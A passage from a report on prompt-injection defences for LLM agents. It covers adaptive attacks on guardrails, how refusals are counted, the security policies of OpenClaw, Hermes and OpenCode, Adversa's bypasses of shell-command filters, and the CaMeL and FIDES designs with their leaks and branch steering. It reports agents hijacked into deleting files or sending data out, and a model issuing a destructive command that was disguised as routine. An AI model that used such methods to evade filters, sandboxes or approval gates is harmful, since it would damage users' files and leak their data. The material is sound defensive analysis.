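Image recognition offers an older precedent. To fool an image classifier, an attacker usually follows its gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to push the classifier towards a mistake. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. The classifiers still made the same kinds of mistakes, and attackers could find them by estimating the gradient in another way. They broke six of the seven defences completely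 and the other partly. Even in that field, researchers kept publishing weak defences. Carlini (2024) broke one that a top conference had accepted, then broke two successive repairs, the second by changing one line of code.

Automated attacks on image classifiers are reliable and need little computation, so a failed attack is at least some evidence for the defence. Automated attacks on LLMs are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still often do better. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask developers to try to break their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

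### Who does the refusing

A guardrail can also get credit for refusals made by the model behind it. Models are trained to refuse many harmful requests, and published results usually add those refusals to the guardrail's blocks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. This takes no extra testing, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and doesn't pass it to the model. Researchers can count the fixed messages, then count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses.

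In one test, the researchers sent 100 disguised harmful requests to a model protected by WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text. WildGuard blocked 28 and passed the other 72 to the model, which refused 34. A results table would show 62 refusals for the defended system, but WildGuard accounted for 28 of them, or 45%. Across two models and two kinds of disguise, its share ranged from 41% to 45%.

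WildGuard blocked 28 requests but probably added fewer than 28 refusals, since the model might have refused some of those requests itself. The model refused 34 of the 72 requests it saw, or 47%. If it had refused the blocked requests at the same rate, it would have caught about 13 of the 28, so WildGuard would have added only about 15 refusals. The number could be even lower if WildGuard blocked mainly the most obvious requests.

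The researchers then changed what WildGuard could read, keeping the guardrail and the underlying requests the same:

- **An image.** When the request arrived as a picture of text, WildGuard blocked none of the 100. Its share of the refusals was 0%.
- **The plain request.** When the researchers showed WildGuard the request without its disguise, it blocked 98 and the model refused about one more. WildGuard's share rose to 99%.

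An attacker can easily produce the image result, and the harm then depends on the model. One model refused few such requests. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% with one text-only guardrail and 61% with another. A guardrail that could read images cut the rate to 2%.

The 99% result could not occur in a real product, because an attacker sends only the disguised version, but evaluators can produce it by accident. The researchers found that the reference software for one defence stores only one version of each prompt, so it cannot separate what the attacker sent from the original request. Four other published testing tools and the benchmark itself had the same limitation. When the researchers retested another defence using only what an attacker would have sent, its largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3.

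Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of refusals made by the guardrail rather than the model does not measure safety. A system whose guardrail does nothing may still be safe if the model refuses reliably. But a buyer choosing a guardrail needs to know what it adds, which requires the developer to publish results for the same model without it.

### Pitfalls in the wider research

Weak testing appears to be common in research on LLMs and security. *Chasing Shadows*, a December 2025 review by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, looked for nine pitfalls in 72 peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the review found.

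The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It fully affected 53 papers (74%), and none of them mentioned it. To show why this matters, the reviewers ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks extracted a secret 4.6% of the time from one version and 16.1% from the other.

Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can affect attack success rates even more. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 18% of the time against the full version of the open model CodeLlama and 70% of the time against the most compressed one. For Llama 2, the most compressed version was more resistant than the full one, so a developer can't apply a standard correction and has to test the version customers will use.

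Nearly half of the papers also generalised their findings to models they had not tested, without enough evidence. In about two-thirds, the models' training data included, or probably included, test material, which can inflate the results.

The review is limited as evidence about defences because many of the papers it covers use LLMs to find or repair software flaws and do not test a defence. A pitfall also does not prove that a paper's result is wrong, and Evertz and colleagues say that careful researchers can fall into one.

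### The case for partial defences

Developers of defences can reply that few real attackers have unlimited time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares combinations of defences, gives competing attacks the same limited number of attempts, because using a commercial model costs money and repeated suspicious requests may get an attacker noticed. Nasr and colleagues set no such limits because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of how hard it was. They accept that filters can block opportunistic attacks and are useful as one part of a larger defence.

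A developer can also make a narrower claim. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to ignore injected instructions, limits its claims to static attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but against most of the set-ups it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They did not count this in their favour, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

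The twelve-defence study also gives some evidence on how much partial defences slow an attacker down. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the automated attack needed a median of 13 attempts to succeed, counting only the scenarios where it did. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching raised the median to 14, PromptGuard to 21 and PIGuard to 46. A few dozen attempts are tedious for a person typing by hand but take an automated attacker very little effort.

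PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. An employer might accept that loss for an agent that handles payments, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

The figures may understate the difficulty of a real attack. The researchers' program received each classifier's confidence that a text was malicious. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback and may have only one chance. That is closer to the first round of Jain and colleagues' test, in which almost no attacks succeeded. But attackers can often practise on their own copy of a product or filter before attacking a victim. The argument about difficulty is therefore strongest for a system that attackers cannot buy or download, and whose operator watches for repeated attempts.

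### Defences that have held up better

Retraining has done better in some later tests. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on attacks chosen for their variety and taught them to check that each action serves the user's request. They then gave two adaptive attack programs around 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks. The highest success rate was on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, where the stronger program hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before the training and 4 afterwards. The tasks were also hard to defend because, as Zorz notes, the researchers had picked ones on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model.

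He and colleagues also retested Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve, on a smaller model than Nasr and colleagues had used. The stronger program succeeded in only five tasks (12.5%), compared with 96% of tasks in the earlier study. This does not show that the defence works, because the same program succeeded in only seven tasks (17.5%) against the small model with no defence.

The GPT-OSS-20B result is better evidence because the attacker had done so well before the training. However, the attack programs ran on a small model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that every model they attacked, including some that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had turned off Google's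 protections outside the model, and the attacker's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. Their results are therefore better evidence of how easily a stranger can direct the model than of how much damage would follow in a finished product.

Controls in ordinary code have also survived some adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on nine set-ups in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in the application's own code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This check had an easier task than Copilot's link filter, which EchoLeak bypassed, because code can find a known secret in an answer fairly easily.

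Progent, another defence outside the model, checks an agent's tool requests against a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers say their attack may have been weak, and they tried only one attack design on one small model. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

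Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which set an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them could not succeed in most of the test scenarios. The twelve defences also did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

Three weeks after the twelve-defence study appeared, Meta, which makes PromptGuard, published advice that does not depend on detecting attacks. It proposed that, until detection becomes reliable, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating externally. Willison called this the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta had originally described any two of the three as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta replaced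 "safe" with "lower risk".

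## Open-source agents and guardrails: what their documentation promises

Developers of open-source agents often go further than Meta did and tell users outright that the safeguards around a model can fail. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, change files and send messages in its user's name. In May 2026, its maintainers warned in the documentation, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup."

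The warning applies to any software. A project's security policy is more informative because it sets out which flaws the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities. If a flaw falls outside the policy, they may never publish an advisory about it.

### What the policies cover

OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as it stood in September 2026, assumes that an attacker can manipulate the language model. It tells users to decide first who can message the agent, then what the agent can reach, and to rely on the model last. This approach is close to David C's advice to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with the model's tools. Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent shares its powers, so they all have to trust each other.

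The maintainers also list the kinds of reports they usually close without action, including reports of prompt injections that don't get past a rule, a login or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). Suppose an OpenClaw agent reads a web page containing instructions to send a private file to a stranger, and the agent follows them. If its settings let it read the file and send the message, the attack has bypassed none of these protections, so it would probably not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft rated EchoLeak, a similar theft from Copilot, as critical.

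An undated version of OpenClaw's security policy lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope. The maintainers have practical reasons for excluding them. They cannot fix weaknesses in other companies' models, and they call the project a "labor of love" with no budget for paid reports. They also complain about the number of AI-generated reports from people who do not understand the issues.

Nous Research, which makes a similar agent called Hermes, defines its security boundary more clearly. Its *Hermes Agent Security Policy* states, as of July 2026: "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." That excludes Hermes's approval gate, which asks the user before running a command that looks destructive, as well as its filter for hiding secrets in output and its scanner for add-ons. Nous Research calls all three useful but does not count bypassing them as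 a vulnerability, and it treats prompt injection on its own the same way. It does accept reports of sandbox escapes, of outsiders giving the agent orders without permission, and of leaked credentials that a safeguard should have protected.

This is a structural claim, and an attacker could refute it by reaching files the sandbox was supposed to protect from inside it. But the user has to set up the sandbox, because Hermes runs commands directly on the user's computer by default. Nous Research states that anyone who keeps this default while the agent reads untrusted material, such as web pages or incoming email, is "outside the supported security posture". Users who add a sandbox also have to choose the right type, because one confines only shell commands and file operations, while the other confines the whole program.

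OpenCode's maintainers similarly describe their coding agent's permission system as a "UX feature", meaning an aid to the user, and say it is "not designed to provide security isolation". They advise anyone who needs isolation to run OpenCode inside a container or a virtual machine.

| Document and date | Main promise | Main disclaimer | Prompt injection | Security boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
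| OpenClaw trust model, 8 September 2026 | Controls on who can message the agent and what it can reach | Command approvals are "guardrails for operator intent" | Not a vulnerability unless it bypasses a rule, login or sandbox | Separate installations, sandboxing and host isolation |
| OpenClaw trust page, 30 May 2026 | Commands not on a list of allowed ones are "denied by default" | "Done wrong, an AI agent is a liability" | A risk that the security programme covers | None singled out |
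| Nous Research policy for Hermes, 22 July 2026 | Isolation by the operating system, if the user sets it up | The approval gate, output filter and scanner are "not boundaries" | Not a vulnerability on its own | The operating system only |
| Nous Research user guide for Hermes, 25 November 2026 | "Defense-in-depth" with eight layers | Rules that block commands are "not a complete shell interpreter" | One layer looks for it in project files | Includes command approval, container isolation and user authorisation |
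| OpenCode security policy, undated | Prompts that keep users aware of what the agent does | OpenCode "does not sandbox the agent" | No mention under "No Sandbox" | A container or virtual machine that the user adds |

### Where the documents disagree

OpenClaw's maintainers wrote on the project's trust page that the agent refuses unlisted commands by default and asks the user for approval. In documentation from the same month, they wrote that a standard single-user installation runs commands without asking, and called that default "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Unless the two pages describe different versions, one of them is wrong. A user could find out which by installing OpenClaw and asking it to run a harmless command.

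OpenClaw's documentation also described command approvals in different ways. In July, its *Security* page listed them under "hard enforcement" against prompt injection, but earlier on the same page it called them guardrails and recommended sandboxing for strong boundaries.

By October, the maintainers had split OpenClaw's documentation into many pages. The new landing page included the sentence "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape" and no longer had the line that no setup is perfectly secure. The defaults described there mostly concern who can reach the agent. For example, a stranger who messages it usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. Limiting who can message the agent does little against instructions hidden in a web page that the user asks it to read.

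Nous Research has also changed its position. In April it wrote that Hermes "protects the operator from LLM actions", but by July it said that nothing inside the agent's own process could contain a hostile model. Yet in November its user guide, *Security*, still promised to cover "every security boundary — from command approval to container isolation". The policy counts behaviour that contradicts the documentation as a vulnerability, so someone who bypassed the approval gate could cite the guide to argue that the bypass qualifies. Nous Research could answer that the policy excludes such bypasses by name, but a user who had read only the guide would not know that.

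### Adversa's survey of command filters

The security company Adversa AI bypassed the approval gate in Hermes, then examined ten other popular open-source agents. *GuardFall*, which the company published on 30 June 2026, reports that attackers could get destructive commands past ten of the eleven. The exception was Continue, a coding assistant.

Many agents compare a command with a list of dangerous patterns before passing it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. These filters are weak because the shell rewrites the text by its own rules before acting on it, and those rules allow many ways of writing the same action. The shell therefore runs different text from what the filter checked. Adversa argues that a longer list does not help, and that a filter with thirty patterns fails as often as one with three.

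Adversa ran its test commands through the filter code of each agent that had a filter. It then ran the agents themselves with Claude Sonnet 4.6, planted instructions in material they would read, such as project files, and checked whether a marker file had survived. The ten failures were of very different kinds:

| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that matches the raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | OpenCode's filter missed all 16 test commands and Goose's missed 22 of 23. Hermes's filter failed against every type of bypass. |
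| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | Cline's filter missed 2 of 13 and Roo-Code's 4 of 18. |
| User approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Nothing stopped a command once automatic approval was on. |
| Sandbox | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The sandbox held by default but gave no protection once the user switched it off. |

Only five of the ten agents had a command filter for Adversa to bypass, and two were safe against these attacks as installed. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) nevertheless described the finding as a single flaw that lets attackers bypass command filters. It also reported that Continue "successfully blocked all tested bypasses", a stronger result than Adversa had found.

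Continue splits a command into parts much as the shell would, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test, apparently leaving the decision on most of them to the user. In the automatic mode of its command-line version, it blocked only six, all of which it had also blocked in the default mode. The other 18 ran or would have run, and two of them altered the marker file.

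That fits poorly with Adversa's warning in the same report that "The operator prompt is not your defense". Adversa's reason is that people switch prompts off when they slow the work down. Continue may encourage this, since it also asks about many harmless commands. Its design is still clearly better than matching raw text, because it caught every test command that it should have blocked or asked about.

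For an attack to succeed, according to Adversa, the model also had to cooperate, and either automatic approval had to be on or the sandbox off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a destructive command when asked directly, but issued it when it looked like a routine part of a project. A malicious project can include a settings file that turns on automatic approval without the user choosing it, as Adversa found with Aider. Neither setting is unusual in the automated systems that companies use to test code changes, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. Adversa's Ben Simon told SecurityWeek that an attacker could use such a system to steal cloud credentials or wipe a development environment.

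Adversa sells security testing, so it gains from alarming results. But it published its test commands and recorded the version of each agent it tested, so maintainers can check the filter results without trusting the company. The live results are less general because Adversa used one model and ran all the attacks on Macs.

### Whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability

Nous Research does not appear to have replied to Adversa directly, but its July policy addresses the same issue. The policy acknowledges that a list of forbidden shell commands is "structurally incomplete" and describes the approval gate as a way to catch mistakes by a cooperative model. The two companies therefore agree that such a filter can't stop an attacker, but they disagree about what to do instead.

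Adversa wants developers to copy Continue's checker, which it calls the only sound defence for an agent that works directly on its user's computer, with access to real files and passwords. Nous Research puts any check that runs inside the agent, however elaborate, in the same category as its own filter, and relies on isolation instead.

Nous Research has the better argument about what deserves to be called a boundary. Adversa acknowledges that some kinds of command still get past Continue's checker, so "sound" is a generous description. But isolation also has limits, because a sandbox doesn't protect what the user puts inside it, and a coding agent usually needs the project's files and sometimes the credentials that go with them. For the many people who will never set up a sandbox, a better filter would probably prevent more harm than a more accurate policy.

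Nous Research has kept working on its filter. By November, Hermes was checking normalised versions of each command as well as the original text, and by default it used a second LLM to judge the risk of commands the filter flagged. Adversa's results for Hermes may therefore be out of date. The user guide still tells users to rely on operating-system permissions and isolation for containment.

Excluding filter bypasses also means that Nous Research doesn't issue security advisories for them, though it welcomes reports of them as ordinary bugs. A company that checks Hermes's advisories before installing it would find none for a broken approval gate, and could easily conclude that Hermes had a better record than a product whose maker treats every bypass as a vulnerability.

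### How a disclaimer turns into a promise

Other developers build products on these agents and describe the agents in their own words. Their descriptions are usually shorter, and a feature's limits are the easiest part to leave out.

The app hermes-agent-macos lets people use Hermes on a Mac. Its *Security Model* lists Hermes's approval policy under the heading "Trust Boundary", although Nous Research insists that approvals are not a boundary. The document promises only that the app will show permission requests faithfully and never bypass them, and the heading seems to be about which program is responsible for what. Even so, a reader could reasonably conclude that the permission requests keep attackers out.

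Commercial sellers can promise more. Space-O AI, a development company, offers "hardened OpenClaw environments" with built-in governance, encryption and compliance controls. These controls may well be useful, but "hardened" does not specify which attacks the product resists, and the model can still follow a hidden instruction.

CoderClaw's *Security* closely follows OpenClaw's documentation and keeps the disclaimer that no setup is perfectly secure. The user guide for Hermes shows that the wording can also become firmer when no outside developer is involved.

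### The case for and against candour

The candid policies are more useful than a phrase like "robust defense-in-depth". An engineer who reads Nous Research's policy learns that the approval gate will not stop an attacker, which kind of sandbox to use, and what would count as a sandbox failure. Microsoft's customers had no comparable account of Copilot's filters before EchoLeak. Volunteers who give their software away can also reasonably set the terms on which they offer it.

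A warning protects only people who read it and can act on it. Most people install OpenClaw "expecting a smarter chatbot", according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Auth0, a company that sells login software, urges OpenClaw's users to read the security documentation, calling it "the part people skip because it is boring". Users would need to know what a gateway, an allowlist and a container are to follow that documentation.

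The policies can also make ordinary users responsible for a decision they never knowingly made. Someone who installs Hermes, keeps the default settings and asks it to summarise a web page is outside the setup Nous Research supports. If the page hijacks the agent and the agent deletes the user's files, under the policy the loss counts as a consequence of the user's "chosen isolation posture", not as a flaw in Hermes.

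Maintainers who believe that only isolation stops a hostile model could turn isolation on by default, as those of OpenHands and SWE-agent do. The agent would then be harder to install and less able to work with the user's own files, an ability that is much of its appeal. An easier improvement would be to show the warning when the risk arises. Hermes already shows a red banner when a user starts a session with approval prompts turned off, and it could show another before reading a web page without a sandbox.

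## CaMeL and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: what a proof about an AI system covers

A sandbox does little to stop an agent that is allowed to read a mailbox and send email from sending the wrong thing to the wrong person. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") addresses this by controlling what an agent does with each piece of data. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or ETH Zurich, described it in March 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assumed that hostile text can fool any model that reads it, so they built ordinary software around the model to reduce what an attacker can achieve by fooling it, rather than training the model to resist attacks.

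### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can plant instructions in them. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

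1. A "privileged" LLM reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the privileged LLM never sees what they contain.
3. To extract the name and the address, the interpreter calls a "quarantined" LLM, which reads the notes but has no tools. Its answer has to fit a set format, such as an email address.
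4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Bob's address came from the notes, so it inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call according to the labels. A policy for email might allow known recipients and ask the user about anyone else.

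Willison had proposed the split between two models in 2023, as the "dual LLM" pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in it. An attacker who edits the notes can't add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will then send them the document while following the plan correctly. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch this substitution. Willison accepted the criticism and called CaMeL the first mitigation they had seen "that claims to provide strong guarantees".

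### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines in terms of a control-flow plan. This plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls, and in what order, for any results the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan made using only the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can affect which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a branch. Text in the meeting notes can't make the assistant delete a file, because the plan has no step that deletes files.

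CaMeL also checks every tool call against the security policies. If nobody has written any policies, control-flow integrity is all that remains.

CaMeL's guarantees hold only if the user's request is trustworthy, because CaMeL turns it directly into a plan. Tallam and Miller (2025) object in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an attacker can use phishing to get a harmful request into the user's own message. The labels and policies must also be correct. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL treats the output of some tools as trusted, so somebody has to decide which tools deserve that trust. Finally, the interpreter must track the labels correctly.

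*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, meaning no proof that its security guarantees hold, and that CaMeL's creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The paper also describes two ways in which secrets can escape CaMeL's labels.

CaMeL can leak secrets in a way that programming-language researchers have known about since the 1970s. Suppose a program starts with a public value and changes it only if a secret bank balance is below some threshold. If the value changes, CaMeL marks it as secret. If it doesn't, the value stays public because CaMeL can't label the result of an instruction it never ran, but anyone who sees the unchanged value can infer that the balance is at or above the threshold.

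The other leak is outside the interpreter, in the ordinary code that lets the agent try again after a policy blocks an attempt. That code doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language called LLMbda, and proved that it has a security property called noninterference. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Noninterference roughly means that changing only the secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of anything a public observer can see, except that the observer may learn something from whether the program finishes. By the same reasoning, untrusted inputs can't affect trusted results. The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs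 that an LLM writes while the agent is running.

But a useful agent sometimes has to act on outside text, so LLMbda lets a program "endorse" an untrusted value, which means treating it as trusted. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda in 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the public benchmark for agents. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user told the agent to make a payment as instructed in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file, and the agent endorsed its contents and made the payment, which did not contradict the theorem.

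### Following the plan and still doing harm

The same kind of gap appeared when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies switched off. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The privileged LLM wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who injected an instruction into the file could therefore choose the tool. Control-flow integrity, as defined above, arguably still held because every branch was in the plan, but most users would say that the attacker had taken over the agent.

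Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found a more practical version of this, which they call branch steering, in agents that work through the screen. A web page shows an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's site, even though the attacker has added nothing to the plan. Policies help little here because software can check what "send an email to this address" means, but "click at this point on the screen" could mean almost anything.

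CaMeL also does not protect the truth of what the agent tells its user. If a hostile document contains false claims, the quarantined LLM may repeat them in a summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly left such attacks out of CaMeL's goals. One of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests was of roughly this kind. The assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark found the attacker's text in the answer. Garby and colleagues put this down to the crude way the benchmark detects success, which is fair, though a traveller who books a bad hotel because of a planted review has still lost money. (The other success was a payment dictated by a document, which Debenedetti and colleagues also placed outside their threat model.)

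Someone has to write policies and keep them up to date, and users have to decide the cases that the policies can't settle. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved", partly because users who see too many requests for approval start to accept them all. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, was nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies. Even a single approval can be hard. If CaMeL asks whether to send Bob's document to an unfamiliar address, the user needs to know Bob's real address to answer well, but a user who knew it might not have asked the assistant to look it up.

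Information can also leak through side effects. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and repeats a harmless web request that many times. No request contains the number, but anyone who can see the server's log can learn it by counting the requests. A program can also reveal information through errors that occur only for certain secret values, or through how long it takes to run. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two such leaks in CaMeL and stated that it "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

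These exceptions tend to disappear when other people describe the system. Schmidt Sciences, a funder of one of CaMeL's creators, writes in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that CaMeL can "resist nearly all known exploits". That turns a claim about the system's structure into something like a success rate. It leaves out that CaMeL's plan also holds against exploits nobody has thought of yet, and that a well-known trick such as a misleading document can still work.

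### What the protection costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Those figures come from a later version of the paper. Tallam and Miller cite 67%, from the first version. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, a month after that version appeared, so the two percentages come from different models. A better privileged LLM probably explains at least part of the increase, since CaMeL can complete a task only if that LLM writes a working program without seeing the data.

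Other researchers have had worse results with CaMeL on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Garby and colleagues, who also have a competing design, found that with CaMeL's policies on, all the attacks failed, but CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

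How much performance an agent loses under CaMeL therefore depends heavily on the policies, and seven percentage points is not a safe estimate for a new product. Some tasks conflict with any strict policy. A user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent then has to let a stranger's text determine whether it acts, which CaMeL is supposed to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

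CaMeL's zero attack success rate is better explained than a filter's. Garby and colleagues sorted the banking test's 144 combinations of a task and an attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. Those attacks would fail however they were worded, so only the other 47 combinations tested the policies. But AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed list, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have not yet thoroughly tested CaMeL and similar systems with attacks designed against them. To design such attacks, attackers would have to look for mistakes in labels, policies and side effects, since better wording alone would not be enough.

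### Giving up the general-purpose agent

Three months after CaMeL appeared, researchers from companies and universities including IBM, Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich turned the idea into advice for developers. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents that can do less. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to arrange this:

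| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | The content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
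| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only by reference | The values behind the references, such as an address |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a full program before the agent reads outside text | The content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database query |

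A customer service chatbot can work well as an action selector, because it can show customers their last order or the page for changing a password without reading anything a stranger wrote. A coding agent restricted in this way loses much more of its usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that, for coding agents, a quarantined model reduce outside documentation to a list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about their paper, approved of giving up generality for safety but suspected that an inventive attacker could fit something harmful into 30 characters. A length limit makes abuse harder, but it is a weaker protection than allowing only a yes-or-no answer, which makes abuse nearly impossible.

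Later researchers have tried to recover some of the lost generality. Agents that work through the screen normally look at it after every step, but CaMeL doesn't let the planner do this. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. That is a heavy loss, although many people had reason to expect that an agent whose planner never sees the screen would hardly work at all.

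Combining several protected agents was unsafe in a system built by Peters-Gill and colleagues. It had three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent's planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

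Every agent had kept control-flow integrity by its own standard, and the system as a whole had lost it. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected on its own and 0.0% with the fix. A buyer who saw only the last two figures would think them practically the same, though only the system with the fix has a guarantee. (*The Same Zero* (2026) is about systems whose attack rates match exactly and whose guarantees differ.)

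### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has begun to ship FIDES, a related design that its researchers published in 2025. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't need a complete plan in advance. A developer can let the main model read hostile text and rely on the checks to block what the model then tries to do.

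Labels can also name the people who may read something. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering emails. One is from Priya and contains confidential sales figures, and another is from Marco, who would like to know them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply written after reading both may go only to people on both lists:

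{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. This example involves no attack, so the labels also protect against the model's ordinary mistakes. But the rule would also stop a reply to Marco about lunch, because the software tracks what the agent has read but not which parts it used. Microsoft admits that such rules can be too restrictive.

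More worryingly, FIDES treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label it, so one forgotten line of code can let an attack through even when the policy engine works exactly as designed. Microsoft says it may change this default and has asked developers for their views. Deliberately chosen labels can also be wrong. For example, GitHub's connector for agents labels files from private code repositories as trusted, but employees sometimes copy outside text into those repositories.

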